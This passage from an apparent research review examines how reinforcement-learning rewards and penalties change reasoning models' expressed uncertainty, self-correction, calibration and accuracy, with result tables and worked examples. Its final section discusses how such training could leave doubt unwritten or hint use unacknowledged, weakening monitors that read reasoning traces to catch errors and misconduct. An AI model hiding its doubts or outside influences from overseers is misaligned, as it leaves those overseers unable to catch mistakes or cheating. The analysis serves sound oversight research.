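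However, the reference is only a length, so it doesn't show when the longer rollout became correct. If one rollout solves the problem directly in 1,000 tokens and another finds and fixes its mistake at token 1,500, the method reduces the credit for the fix. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest correct answer isn't always a suitable reference, especially on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

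They tested two models on eight benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The second group in the table is AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA and reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Model | Benchmarks | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Four in mathematics | 64.9 → 68.7 | 6,467 → 3,048 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME, GPQA, LSAT | 27.0 → 29.9 | 14,477 → 6,894 |
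| R1-Distill-7B | Four in mathematics | 74.1 → 75.2 | 4,712 → 2,510 |
| R1-Distill-7B | AIME, GPQA, LSAT | 45.1 → 47.1 | 11,631 → 5,940 |

The larger model's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.7% to 91.7%. When the researchers penalized the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead, it scored 88.5%. This suggests that late, high-entropy tokens are among the safer ones to discourage. The results don't include a count of repaired errors.

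### Shorter traces that keep their checks

In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) changed self-distillation so that it shortened traces without reducing how densely they expressed doubt. Their method doesn't penalize uncertainty or reward correctness. As in other forms of self-distillation, a teacher that has the solution grades the student's text token by token. The student also learns to match the teacher's attention, which is how much weight a model gives each earlier position in the text. Because the student can't see the solution, the method drops the weights on the solution and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the teacher puts 0.5 on the solution, 0.4 on the problem and 0.1 on earlier reasoning, the student's target is 0.8 on the problem and 0.2 on earlier reasoning.

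Distillation with the attention target raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four competition sets from 46.8% to 50.8%, while distillation without it lowered accuracy to 42.4%. The two other model sizes also did best with the attention target. In Qwen3-4B, the rate of the ten doubt words that Kim and colleagues had used stayed at 12 to 14 per 1,000 tokens throughout training with the target. Without it, the rate rose as high as 23, and responses grew longer while accuracy fell.

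At the end of training, the model with the attention target also wrote "check" more often than the model without it (1.21 times per 1,000 tokens versus 0.46) and "wait" less often (3.58 versus 7.42). It apparently kept its explicit verification and repeated its doubts less. It used 13.7 doubt words per 1,000 tokens in wrong answers and 12.1 in right ones, a small gap that harder problems alone could produce. Arib and colleagues didn't check whether the doubts led to repairs, and they tested only competition mathematics.

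The rise in doubt without the attention target conflicts with most earlier results on self-distillation. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, reports that the same kind of training cut reflection words in Qwen3-4B from 3.6 to 2.2 per response, and that Intuitor's self-certainty reward cut them to 0.8. In the experiment by Arib and colleagues, long reasoning was switched on for the teacher but off for the student during training, so the student may have picked up the teacher's longer style, as Adhinarta and colleagues found in the original version of the method.

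### What each design spares

| Method | What it spares | Comparison with ordinary GRPO | Unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy Trend Reward | Early doubt; wrong answers | No | Science, programming |
| Spike penalty | Uncertainty spread through the whole trace | No | None |
| ERR+ | Doubt that the model resolves | Yes | Science |
| Difficulty-aware compression | Hard problems; wrong answers | No | None |
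| Adaptive Entropy-Sparing | Everything before the reference length; wrong answers | No | Science, law test |
| Attention self-distillation | Explicit checks, as a result of training | No | None |

When an uncertainty penalty exempts wrong answers, the ordinary reward still discourages any doubt expressed in those rollouts. The exemption mainly prevents a model from earning more reward for a short or confident wrong answer than for a long or hesitant one.

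For most of these methods, the reported gain is over an untrained model, so the reward for correctness could have produced some or all of it, and ordinary GRPO might have done better. That reward is less likely to explain the drop in tokens, since GRPO made three of the four models in the *ERR+* tests write more.

None of the six studies measured how many errors a model found and fixed, so higher accuracy could hide a loss of self-correction. The tests on science, law and programming are some evidence against a large loss, because unfamiliar problems should expose it, but they don't rule it out.

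Training can also score an expression of doubt by its effect on the answer's probability. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a step that contains a reflection word only if the step makes the reference answer more probable. The "Wait, is that right?" in the opening example would earn this reward if it made 47 more probable, even if it also made the model less certain.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) compares each candidate answer in a trace with the correct one and gives credit to segments that lead towards it. The recount that corrects 53 to 47 would gain credit, while a "wait" that changed 47 to 53 would lose it. On competition mathematics, the method averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary GRPO training and 58.1% for a GRPO variant. It reduced hedging and abandoned approaches, and led to more productive self-correction than these baselines. This is direct evidence that training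 can reduce doubt without suppressing self-correction, but the method needs the correct answer to tell useful doubt from useless doubt.

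## Training that protects exploration or punishes early certainty

If suppressing uncertainty damages reasoning, protecting it should improve reasoning. Since 2025, researchers have tried giving extra credit to uncertain steps, keeping entropy from falling at selected positions, and penalizing models for settling on an answer early or for being confidently wrong. Most of these methods beat ordinary training, a few by a wide margin. But they protect different kinds of uncertainty, and one leaves the model with lower entropy than ordinary training.

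### Extra credit for uncertain steps

Cheng and colleagues, who found raised entropy in sentences about checking, turned that finding into a training method. They add a term to the advantage Aₜ of each token:

new advantage = Aₜ + min(αHₜ, |Aₜ|/κ),

with α = 0.4 for GRPO and κ = 2. Training treats the entropy Hₜ as a fixed number, so the model gets no direct credit for spreading out its probabilities. The cap of half the original advantage means that the term can never turn a penalty into a reward.

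Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and a "wait" appears at a position with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy term adds 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.28 to the word's advantage. This raises the advantage from +1.73 to +2.01 in a right rollout and from −0.58 to −0.30 in a wrong one, so training discourages the word in wrong rollouts about half as much as it would without the term. The advantage of a word written with near certainty hardly changes in either case.

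The method strengthens whichever word the model happened to write at an uncertain point, so the model tends to become surer of that word. After 2,000 steps, policy entropy was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it. Yet the model with lower entropy wrote more sentences about checking, which it had apparently learned to do with more certainty, and its responses kept getting longer after those of the ordinary run had begun to shrink.

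Cheng and colleagues report both pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@k, with k set to 256 for AIME and 16 for MATH-500.

| Model and test | Pass@1: GRPO → with the term (%) | Pass@k before training (%) | Pass@k: GRPO → with the term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 11.9 → 12.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 → 53.3 |
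| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 55.3 → 58.5 | 88.8 | 65.4 → 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 30.9 → 33.7 | 70.0 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.3 → 17.6 | 50.7 | 57.4 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 83.0 → 83.1 | 88.6 | 94.6 → 94.8 |

The gains in pass@1 are small. The changes in pass@k are larger, but one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems. For the general-purpose model, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@k on two of the three tests, and the extra term recovered less than half of the loss on MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO did not lower pass@k for the mathematics model, so the extra term had no loss to offset.

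In one pair of traces, the model that backtracked got the right answer, but its abridged trace doesn't show how. The problem describes a list of positive integers that add up to 30, with 9 as the only mode and a whole-number median that isn't in the list, and asks for the sum of their squares. The ordinary model settled on 1, 9, 9, 9, 7, which doesn't add up to 30. The other model tried lists of five, six, seven and eight numbers, went back to six "with a different strategy", and gave the correct answer, 236. No list of six numbers meets the conditions, and the answer comes from a list of four, 5, 7, 9 and 9.

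### Why a plain entropy bonus fails

A plain entropy bonus rewards entropy wherever it occurs. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two bonus weights. A weight of 0.001 did little to stop entropy from falling. With a weight of 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model then gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary and wrote meaningless text.

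The size of the vocabulary is one reason an entropy bonus may not protect useful exploration. A choice between two sensible, equally likely words has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while an equal spread over 150,000 tokens has 11.9. A model can therefore raise the bonus far more by making nonsense likelier than by keeping two sensible methods open.

Longer traces make this worse. Suppose a bonus shifts 0.1% of the probability at each position to tokens that ruin the argument. A 32-token trace would contain none of them 97% of the time, but a 512-token trace only 60% of the time. Consistent with this, *TRE* (2026) reports that the mildest bonus it tested gave significant gains at a length of 32 but no longer helped at 512.

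Jiang, Li and colleagues therefore restrict the bonus in three ways, in a method called SIREN:

1. At each position, they keep only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability, and calculate entropy over those alone.
2. They apply the bonus only at the most uncertain positions in each trace.
3. They replace "more entropy is better" with a target, the level measured at the start of training, and penalize the squared distance from it in either direction.

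If "so" has a probability of 0.60, "wait" has 0.35 and all other tokens share 0.05, a cumulative cut-off of 90% keeps only "so" and "wait". Their entropy after rescaling is 0.66 nats, and spreading the remaining 5% over more junk tokens no longer raises it.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The comparison run uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

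| Training | Accuracy per attempt (%) | Accuracy of the majority answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain bonus, weight 0.001 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| SIREN without the limit to likely tokens | 43.1 | 49.2 |
| SIREN without the limit to uncertain positions | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| SIREN without the target | 30.6 | 44.3 |

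SIREN kept entropy higher than the other stable runs did and scored best on both measures. It also had the best averages on a smaller Qwen model and on Llama 3.1-8B. However, about four fifths of its gain in majority accuracy over Dr. GRPO came from seven problems in the two AIME sets. Removing any one of the three restrictions on the entropy bonus lowered accuracy per attempt below that of the run with no bonus.

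The third row is a retest of the method by Cheng and colleagues, which did slightly worse here than training without an entropy term. Their original gains in pass@1 were small, and this result suggests that those gains depend on the training set-up.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that a plain entropy bonus can fail to help when the space of possible responses is huge and good ones are rare. It also limits the bonus to a smaller set of tokens. Models have reached strong results both with and without an explicit bonus, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so high entropy is evidently not required for good reasoning.

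### Cutting a trace to see when the answer was fixed

Entropy doesn't show whether a model has already chosen its answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured this more directly:

1. They let the model write a full trace and recorded its final answer.
2. They cut the trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length.
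3. At each cut, they made the model answer at once, several times, and recorded how often it gave the same answer as at the end.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between this agreement and the position of the cut. It is 1 if agreement rises at every cut and near zero if there is no trend.

In the opening example, cutting the trace after "which makes 53" would probably produce 53, and cutting it after the recount would produce 47, so agreement with the final answer would rise late in the trace. If the model had settled on 53 before writing anything, agreement would be high throughout. Gai and colleagues call a trace prematurely confident when the correlation is below 0.4. This rule can also flag a trace that wavers between answers without any trend, which is nearly the opposite of early certainty.

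They applied the test to two models with 32 billion parameters and had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for logical flaws in each trace:

| Test | Flaws per trace, early certainty | Flaws per trace, gradual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (long stories with clues) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

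The direction is the same on all four tests, but only the commonsense test shows a large gap. On MuSR, the order of the two groups flipped at some other thresholds. Wrong answers alone don't explain the commonsense result. Among right answers, 12.5% of those with early certainty had a flawed trace, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones, at a threshold of 0.5.

The size of the gap also depends on the auditor. On CommonsenseQA, o3-mini found flaws in 40.0% of the early-certainty traces and 16.2% of the gradual ones. With DeepSeek-R1 as the auditor, the figures were 30.0% and 20.4%. One of the flaws that Gai and colleagues print looks like a mistake by the auditor. The question asks which idea James would not like. The model writes that he would probably favour option D, then chooses A. Gai and colleagues count this as an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, but if James would favour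 D, rejecting D is consistent.

These comparisons use finished traces, so they can't show that early certainty causes the flaws. A model may commit early on the questions it understands badly.

### Rewarding movement towards the right answer

To test for a causal effect, Gai and colleagues trained models against early certainty. They cut each rollout at six points and recorded the share c of immediate answers that were right. They then multiplied the six shares by fixed weights, added up the results, and subtracted a multiple η of the sum from the rollout's advantage:

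score = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀.

The training measure compares the early answers with the reference answer, rather than with the model's own final answer as in the study of flaws. Gai and colleagues chose this comparison because a program can check it easily and a failed rollout can still earn credit for getting close.

The change matters a great deal for what training rewards. These are invented traces for the opening example, where 47 is right and 53 is wrong:

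| Trace | Share right at the six cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from 53 to 47 halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| Becomes steadily surer of 47 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.7 |
| Certain of 47 throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Certain of 53 throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Changes from 47 to 53 halfway | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.9 |

Training subtracts the score, so a negative score is a bonus, and the largest bonus goes to a trace that replaces a wrong answer with a right one. A trace in which 53 is the answer with high certainty from beginning to end gets no extra penalty, so the method is closer to rewarding self-correction than to penalizing certainty.

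The main tests used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. On the harder version, Qwen2.5-3B solved 19.1% of problems after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after the new training. On the easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Three Qwen3 models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points on science questions. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 32.2% to 35.1%.

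Part of the 42-point gain comes from the credit for failed rollouts. When Gai and colleagues applied the score only to rollouts with a correct final answer, the gain was 24 points. They attribute those 24 points to the penalty on early certainty, but the bonus for traces that begin wrong and end right could equally explain them, since the score combines the two.

The gain is surprisingly large given that η was only 0.01 on the hard puzzles. At that setting, the score can change an advantage by at most 0.009, while a correct rollout in a group with two successes already has an advantage of +1.73. The comparison run may explain some of the gain. After ordinary GRPO, 128 attempts per problem solved only 24.0% of the hard puzzles, compared with 19.1% for a single attempt, so the rollouts had become nearly identical. With the new training, 128 attempts solved 81.2%. A small change to the advantages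 early in training might have kept the new run's rollouts from becoming nearly identical too. The paper's appendix also puts accuracy after ordinary training at about 30%, which would reduce the gain to about 31 points.

### Early certainty from ordinary training

Gai and colleagues found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO moved less towards the right answer on harder puzzles than on easier ones. Its average score was −0.018 on the harder puzzles and −0.276 on the easier ones, where a value nearer zero means less movement. This is surprising because a quick guess seldom works on a hard problem, which ought to teach the model to reason before it answers.

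Failed rollouts explain part of this, because a rollout that never comes near the right answer scores zero. If all wrong rollouts scored zero, the correct ones would average about −0.35 on the easier puzzles and −0.09 on the harder ones. Even the correct rollouts on the harder puzzles would then show little progress between start and finish.

Their explanation depends on how much more accurate a model is when it works towards its answer gradually than when it commits early, and on how often it already works gradually at the start of training. On hard problems a model rarely produces a gradual trace that succeeds, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to strengthen. This resembles the checking example in the theory of lock-in, where the better option loses because the model seldom tries it, although this case involves no penalty on uncertainty.

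In extreme cases, models stop writing out their reasoning. Some of the Countdown models ended up giving only an equation. When Gai and colleagues told one of these models to explain its thinking, it solved 59% of 100 problems, compared with 98% for a model that had kept its written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues saw Llama models stop writing intermediate steps within a few iterations of ordinary training.

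Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model commit to an answer too early, even without a confidence reward or an entropy penalty. If ordinary training has already removed most of a model's tendency to reconsider, penalizing uncertainty may do little further harm, while protecting exploration may help a lot.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward permits confident guessing

The same reward also doesn't discourage confident errors. Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is p whatever the value of q, so a model that always claims to be 100% sure loses no reward. A guess with a 5% chance of being right also earns more on average than admitting ignorance, which earns 0.

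*Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, subtracts a Brier score from the reward. With probability p the answer is right and the reward is 1 − (1 − q)². Otherwise it is −q². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows both incentives. For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, because that makes the second term zero. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

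Suppose the model's answer, 47, has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it claims certainty. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance of being right, and stating 40%, would earn only 0.16. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still has a small positive expected reward of 0.01 at a stated confidence of 10%, but at 90% its expected reward is −0.63.

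The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives no penalty. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, fails even when combined with a reward for correctness, because the honest answer then earns an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

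In GRPO, the combined reward also lets the model learn from a group in which every rollout fails. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, four given with 90% confidence and four with 50%, their rewards are −0.81 and −0.25 and their advantages are −1 and +1, so training favours the less confident answers.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of source text. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

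| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error almost exactly equaled the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model that always reported full confidence would produce the same numbers. The trained model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

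The Brier score removed nearly all of this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions it cut the error by more than half, to 21 points, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the error on unfamiliar questions was 0.25 with the Brier score and 0.49 without it, while accuracy was 50.9% with it and 52.5% without it.

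*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's confidence even in wrong answers on AIME 2024, which agrees with Damani and colleagues. But it also found that existing methods for improving calibration lowered the model's accuracy.

This kind of training makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, which is separate from its ability to repair an error. In the format that Damani and colleagues used, the model gives its answer, then discusses its uncertainty, and then states a number, so the discussion can't correct the answer. The discussion also affected calibration less than the reward did. Removing the discussion raised the trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the ordinary model for one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model can therefore report its confidence fairly accurately while writing very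 little about its doubts.

### More credit for unsure successes

*Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to adjust the advantage of a whole rollout. It measures confidence as self-certainty plus a constant, which is essentially the quantity that Intuitor rewards, but here higher confidence reduces the credit for a right answer. If z is a rollout's confidence relative to its group, in standard deviations, the method multiplies the advantage by exp(−αz) when the answer is right and by exp(αz) when it is wrong, with α = 0.25.

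With two right rollouts out of eight, the adjustment looks like this:

| Rollout | One standard deviation less confident | One standard deviation more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right (+1.73) | +2.22 | +1.35 |
| Wrong (−0.58) | −0.45 | −0.74 |

The method rewards a success more when the model was unsure and penalizes a failure more when the model was confident. A second, much smaller adjustment penalizes tokens that the model chose with high certainty.

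Xie and colleagues compared the method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that already includes protection against entropy collapse. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks averaged 54.7% with the method and 48.2% with DAPO over four runs with different random seeds. The repeated runs make this better evidence than most of the results above. A model trained with the method on mathematics alone also beat its DAPO counterpart by 5.3 and 5.6 points on two programming tests and by 3.5 points on a general knowledge test. Entropy fell early in training and then recovered, while responses grew longer.

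One of their printed traces contains a useful doubt. The problem is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD with all four corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and its diagonals crossing at the origin. If t is the square of the slope of BD, then BD² = 480(1 + t)/(6 − 5t), which grows with t.

The model first found that a line through the origin meets the hyperbola only if t is below 6/5. It then wrote "Wait, let me double-check. Does this apply to both diagonals?" It does, and because the diagonals are perpendicular, t must also be above 5/6. This gives the right answer, 480. Without the second condition, t could be zero and the formula would give 80, which is what the comparison model answered. The check was proactive, since no contradiction had appeared in the text. This is a single example that the researchers selected, and they didn't count how often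 such checks succeeded.

### What the gains imply for a penalty

These results make the worry about uncertainty penalties more plausible. Models did better when training gave more credit to correct answers they were unsure of, or to traces that moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and a uniform penalty discourages both. The pass@k gains in several studies support the claim about exploration more directly than the claim about self-correction.

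But a benefit from protecting exploration doesn't show that penalizing uncertainty does harm. Each study compares a protected model with an ordinary one, and the difference between an ordinary model and a penalized one could be different. The runs by Jin and colleagues ended with very different entropies but similar accuracy, so there may be a wide range of entropy in which neither protection nor a mild penalty affects accuracy much.

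Selective penalties, such as those that trim late doubt from correct traces, also improved accuracy. If training can benefit from both protecting some uncertainty and removing some, the gains may come from choosing which uncertainty to keep. Nearly all the successful methods of both kinds use the correct answer to make that choice. The entropy bonus that ignores correctness and position was the least reliable way to protect uncertainty, and rewards for certainty that ignore correctness were the most damaging way to discourage it.

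None of these studies measured the share of errors that a model went on to repair.

Gai and colleagues did train some models in the reverse direction, with η at −1, to encourage early certainty. The accuracy gap between these models and those trained at +1 widened as the puzzles got harder, then shrank on the hardest ones, where both kinds of model failed. But reversing the sign also reverses the table of scores, so a trace that corrects 53 to 47 now loses 0.9, and one that changes a correct 47 to 53 gains 0.9. The training therefore punished successful self-correction outright, which is much harsher than penalizing uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't supply the missing experiment.

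## Whether overseers lose a warning sign

When a model expresses doubt but corrects nothing, the doubt can still show readers which answers to check. People and automated monitors read reasoning traces to catch likely mistakes and misconduct, such as cheating on a test or acting without permission. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts both as part of monitoring. Visible hesitation, such as "Wait, is that right?", may point to a mistake like a miscount. It is less useful for catching misconduct, because a model that cheats on purpose need not be unsure of anything.

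The evidence on what overseers would lose is indirect. None of the studies described above or below trained a model to hesitate less and then tested whether a monitor caught fewer of its errors or less of its misconduct.

### How well hesitation predicts errors

Hesitation can warn an overseer of errors as long as it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This holds even when the hesitation and the errors are both caused by the problem being hard.

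Models hedge, or use wording that signals uncertainty, more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but not by enough to make hedging a good warning sign. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured hedging in models' answers rather than their traces, and found it in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. An overseer who relied on hedging to spot errors would therefore miss about three quarters of them and wrongly flag about one in nine right answers.

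Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Given 1,000 answers, a reviewer who checked only the hedged ones would read 172 and find 110 of the 444 errors, compared with about 76 if they checked 172 answers at random. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.56, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means hedging gives no information about which answers are wrong, and 1 means it separates wrong from right perfectly.

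*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it lets through. By that measure, hedging scores 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.22, while flagging answers by coin toss scores 0.25.

Hedging was also a poor sign that a model was guessing. Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* didn't specify what they referred to, so models had to guess the meaning to answer. These answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. Models hedged 27.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 22.3% on complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

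Hesitation in traces could be more informative, but models vary widely in how much they express. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics data, the averages for the smallest model imply that a change of course appeared in about 3.3% of traces with a wrong answer and 1.2% of those with a right one. An alarm based on these changes would rarely flag a right answer, but it would miss nearly all the wrong ones.

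Models that reason at length have the opposite problem. The distilled model that Kim and colleagues studied wrote about 180 doubt words per response, so the presence of one doesn't help an overseer spot a mistake. The overseer would have to look at the density of doubt words or where they fall. Arib and colleagues found only a small difference in density between wrong and right answers. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which examined models that classify classroom talk, also found that words such as "might" and "could" were denser in incorrect reasoning. As for location, Kim and colleagues' estimate of 24% means that a reader who checked every doubt would find correct work about three times out of four.

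Much of this hesitation does not change the model's answer. In three models with 32 billion parameters, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that about 87% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per rollout. Repeated checks of this kind can mislead a reader by drawing attention to sound work, or by making an answer look well tested when the checks had no effect on it.

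But some hesitation is genuine. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two large models' answers from their internal activations. Backtracking and moments of apparent insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift. This can be true even if most responses contain a single answer, because a model's confidence in an answer can rise without the answer changing. The comparison is between whole responses, so a response with one real shift may also contain many checks that have no effect.

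Signals that don't depend on words seem to work better. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that on MATH-500, 63.7% of traces whose entropy fell at every step were correct, compared with 30.4% of the rest. On the full GSM8K set, the figures were 93.2% and 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations that achieved the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.95, though the model and task differed from those in the hedging study.

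These signals require access to the model's probabilities or activations, which people who see only the text don't have. Training could also weaken the signals. A reward for falling entropy would make a steady fall more common, and if this also happened in wrong answers, a steady fall would no longer suggest that an answer was right.

### Where the doubt might go

When a penalty removes written doubt, the model may have less to doubt because it makes fewer mistakes, or it may be correcting mistakes without writing the corrections down. The doubt may also persist in the model's activations without appearing in the text, or the model may express it in other words.

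In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. It expresses doubt in 12 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. A reviewer checks every answer flagged for doubt and corrects the errors. The flags come either from a search for listed words or from a judge (a person or another model) that reads for meaning.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Errors left after a word search | Errors left after a judge's reading |
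|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubt resolved | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubt unwritten | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Doubt reworded | 20 | 20 | 8 |

If the model has resolved its uncertainty, the reviewer loses nothing and has 36 fewer checks to do. If the model is still uncertain but no longer writes it down, the reviewer misses 12 more errors, even though the model is as accurate as before. If the model expresses its uncertainty in different words, reviewers can still see the warning unless they rely on a word list.

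Accuracy on unfamiliar problems can show whether the model resolved its doubts, and a judge can show whether it reworded them. Researchers would need a probe to confirm that the model still has doubts it doesn't write down. They would have to retrain the probe after the penalty, because training may change how the activations represent doubt. If accuracy hasn't improved and neither the judge nor the probe finds any doubt, the model has become sure of its mistakes. That would be the worst outcome for an overseer, who would have no signal left to recover.

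Nearly all the training studies measured accuracy, but few measured anything else. After self-distillation, Kim and colleagues' model was less accurate, and GPT-5.4, reading for meaning, found fewer than half as many expressions of uncertainty as before. The model had therefore neither resolved all its doubts nor merely reworded them. Without a probe, it's unclear whether the model still had doubts it didn't write down or was confident in wrong answers. The ten-word penalty also lowered accuracy, so it didn't just resolve doubts, but because the drop was in listed words, the model may have expressed its doubts in other words.

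With the selective penalties, accuracy mostly held or rose while traces became shorter, which is consistent with the models resolving their doubts or dropping needless ones. Given 100 doubts, 76 about correct work and 24 about wrong work, a penalty that removed 50 of the 76 and kept all 24 would raise the share that point to a real error from 24% to 48%, making hesitation a better warning sign. None of the studies of selective penalties tested whether this happens.

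None of the penalty experiments used a probe for doubt either. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* gives a reason to try one. The researchers asked models how confident they were after each proposed answer and found a direction in the activations that separated high stated confidence from low. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the stated confidence. It also changed the probability of backtracking, about as well as a direction derived from examples of backtracking did. If confidence and backtracking are this closely connected, a penalty on backtracking might raise the model's internal confidence instead of just removing signs of doubt from its output.

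A model's activations can also show doubt when it writes no reasoning. Cui and Ye studied a model that reasons without words, and its probabilities stayed spread across the options when none of them was right.

The closest measurements after training used token probabilities. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Jin and colleagues' entropy penalty made right and wrong responses harder to tell apart, while Intuitor's self-certainty training made it easier.

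### Hesitation and misconduct

Little evidence connects hesitation to misconduct. The closest is a safety test by Gai and colleagues, who compared models trained with and without their reward for gradual confidence. They added a misleading hint to each mathematics problem and used a pattern-based detector to record whether the trace acknowledged it. On AIME problems, the acknowledgment rate was 15.2% after ordinary GRPO and 22.2% after training with the reward. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of the grade-school set, it rose from 5.4% to 8.2%.

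Their explanation is that a model that settles on an answer early uses the hint without mentioning it and then writes a justification, whereas a model that works towards its answer is more likely to write down what influenced it. If so, a penalty that encouraged early commitment could also hide outside influences that an overseer would want to know about.

That result doesn't show that words of doubt expose misconduct. The test didn't count hesitation, and a trace can mention a hint without using it. Even with the new training, 78% of the AIME traces and 92% of the GSM-Hard traces didn't acknowledge the hint. The training also rewarded self-correction directly, so several behaviors may have changed at once.

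A penalty could also shorten traces, which could make misconduct harder to detect. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they read traces than when they see only actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. Some of the selective methods cut traces by half or more. The effect on a monitor depends on how much information the lost text contained, however, and eight repetitions of the same answer contain little.

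*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies a reward on the trace as aligned with the reward on the output, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. A penalty on unnecessary rechecks would be roughly orthogonal, because the model can drop them and still answer correctly. A penalty on a doubt that the model needs to reach the right answer would be in conflict. The model could then earn both rewards only by doing the check without writing the doubt, or by wording the doubt differently. Overseers would therefore lose the warning in the cases where it was informative.

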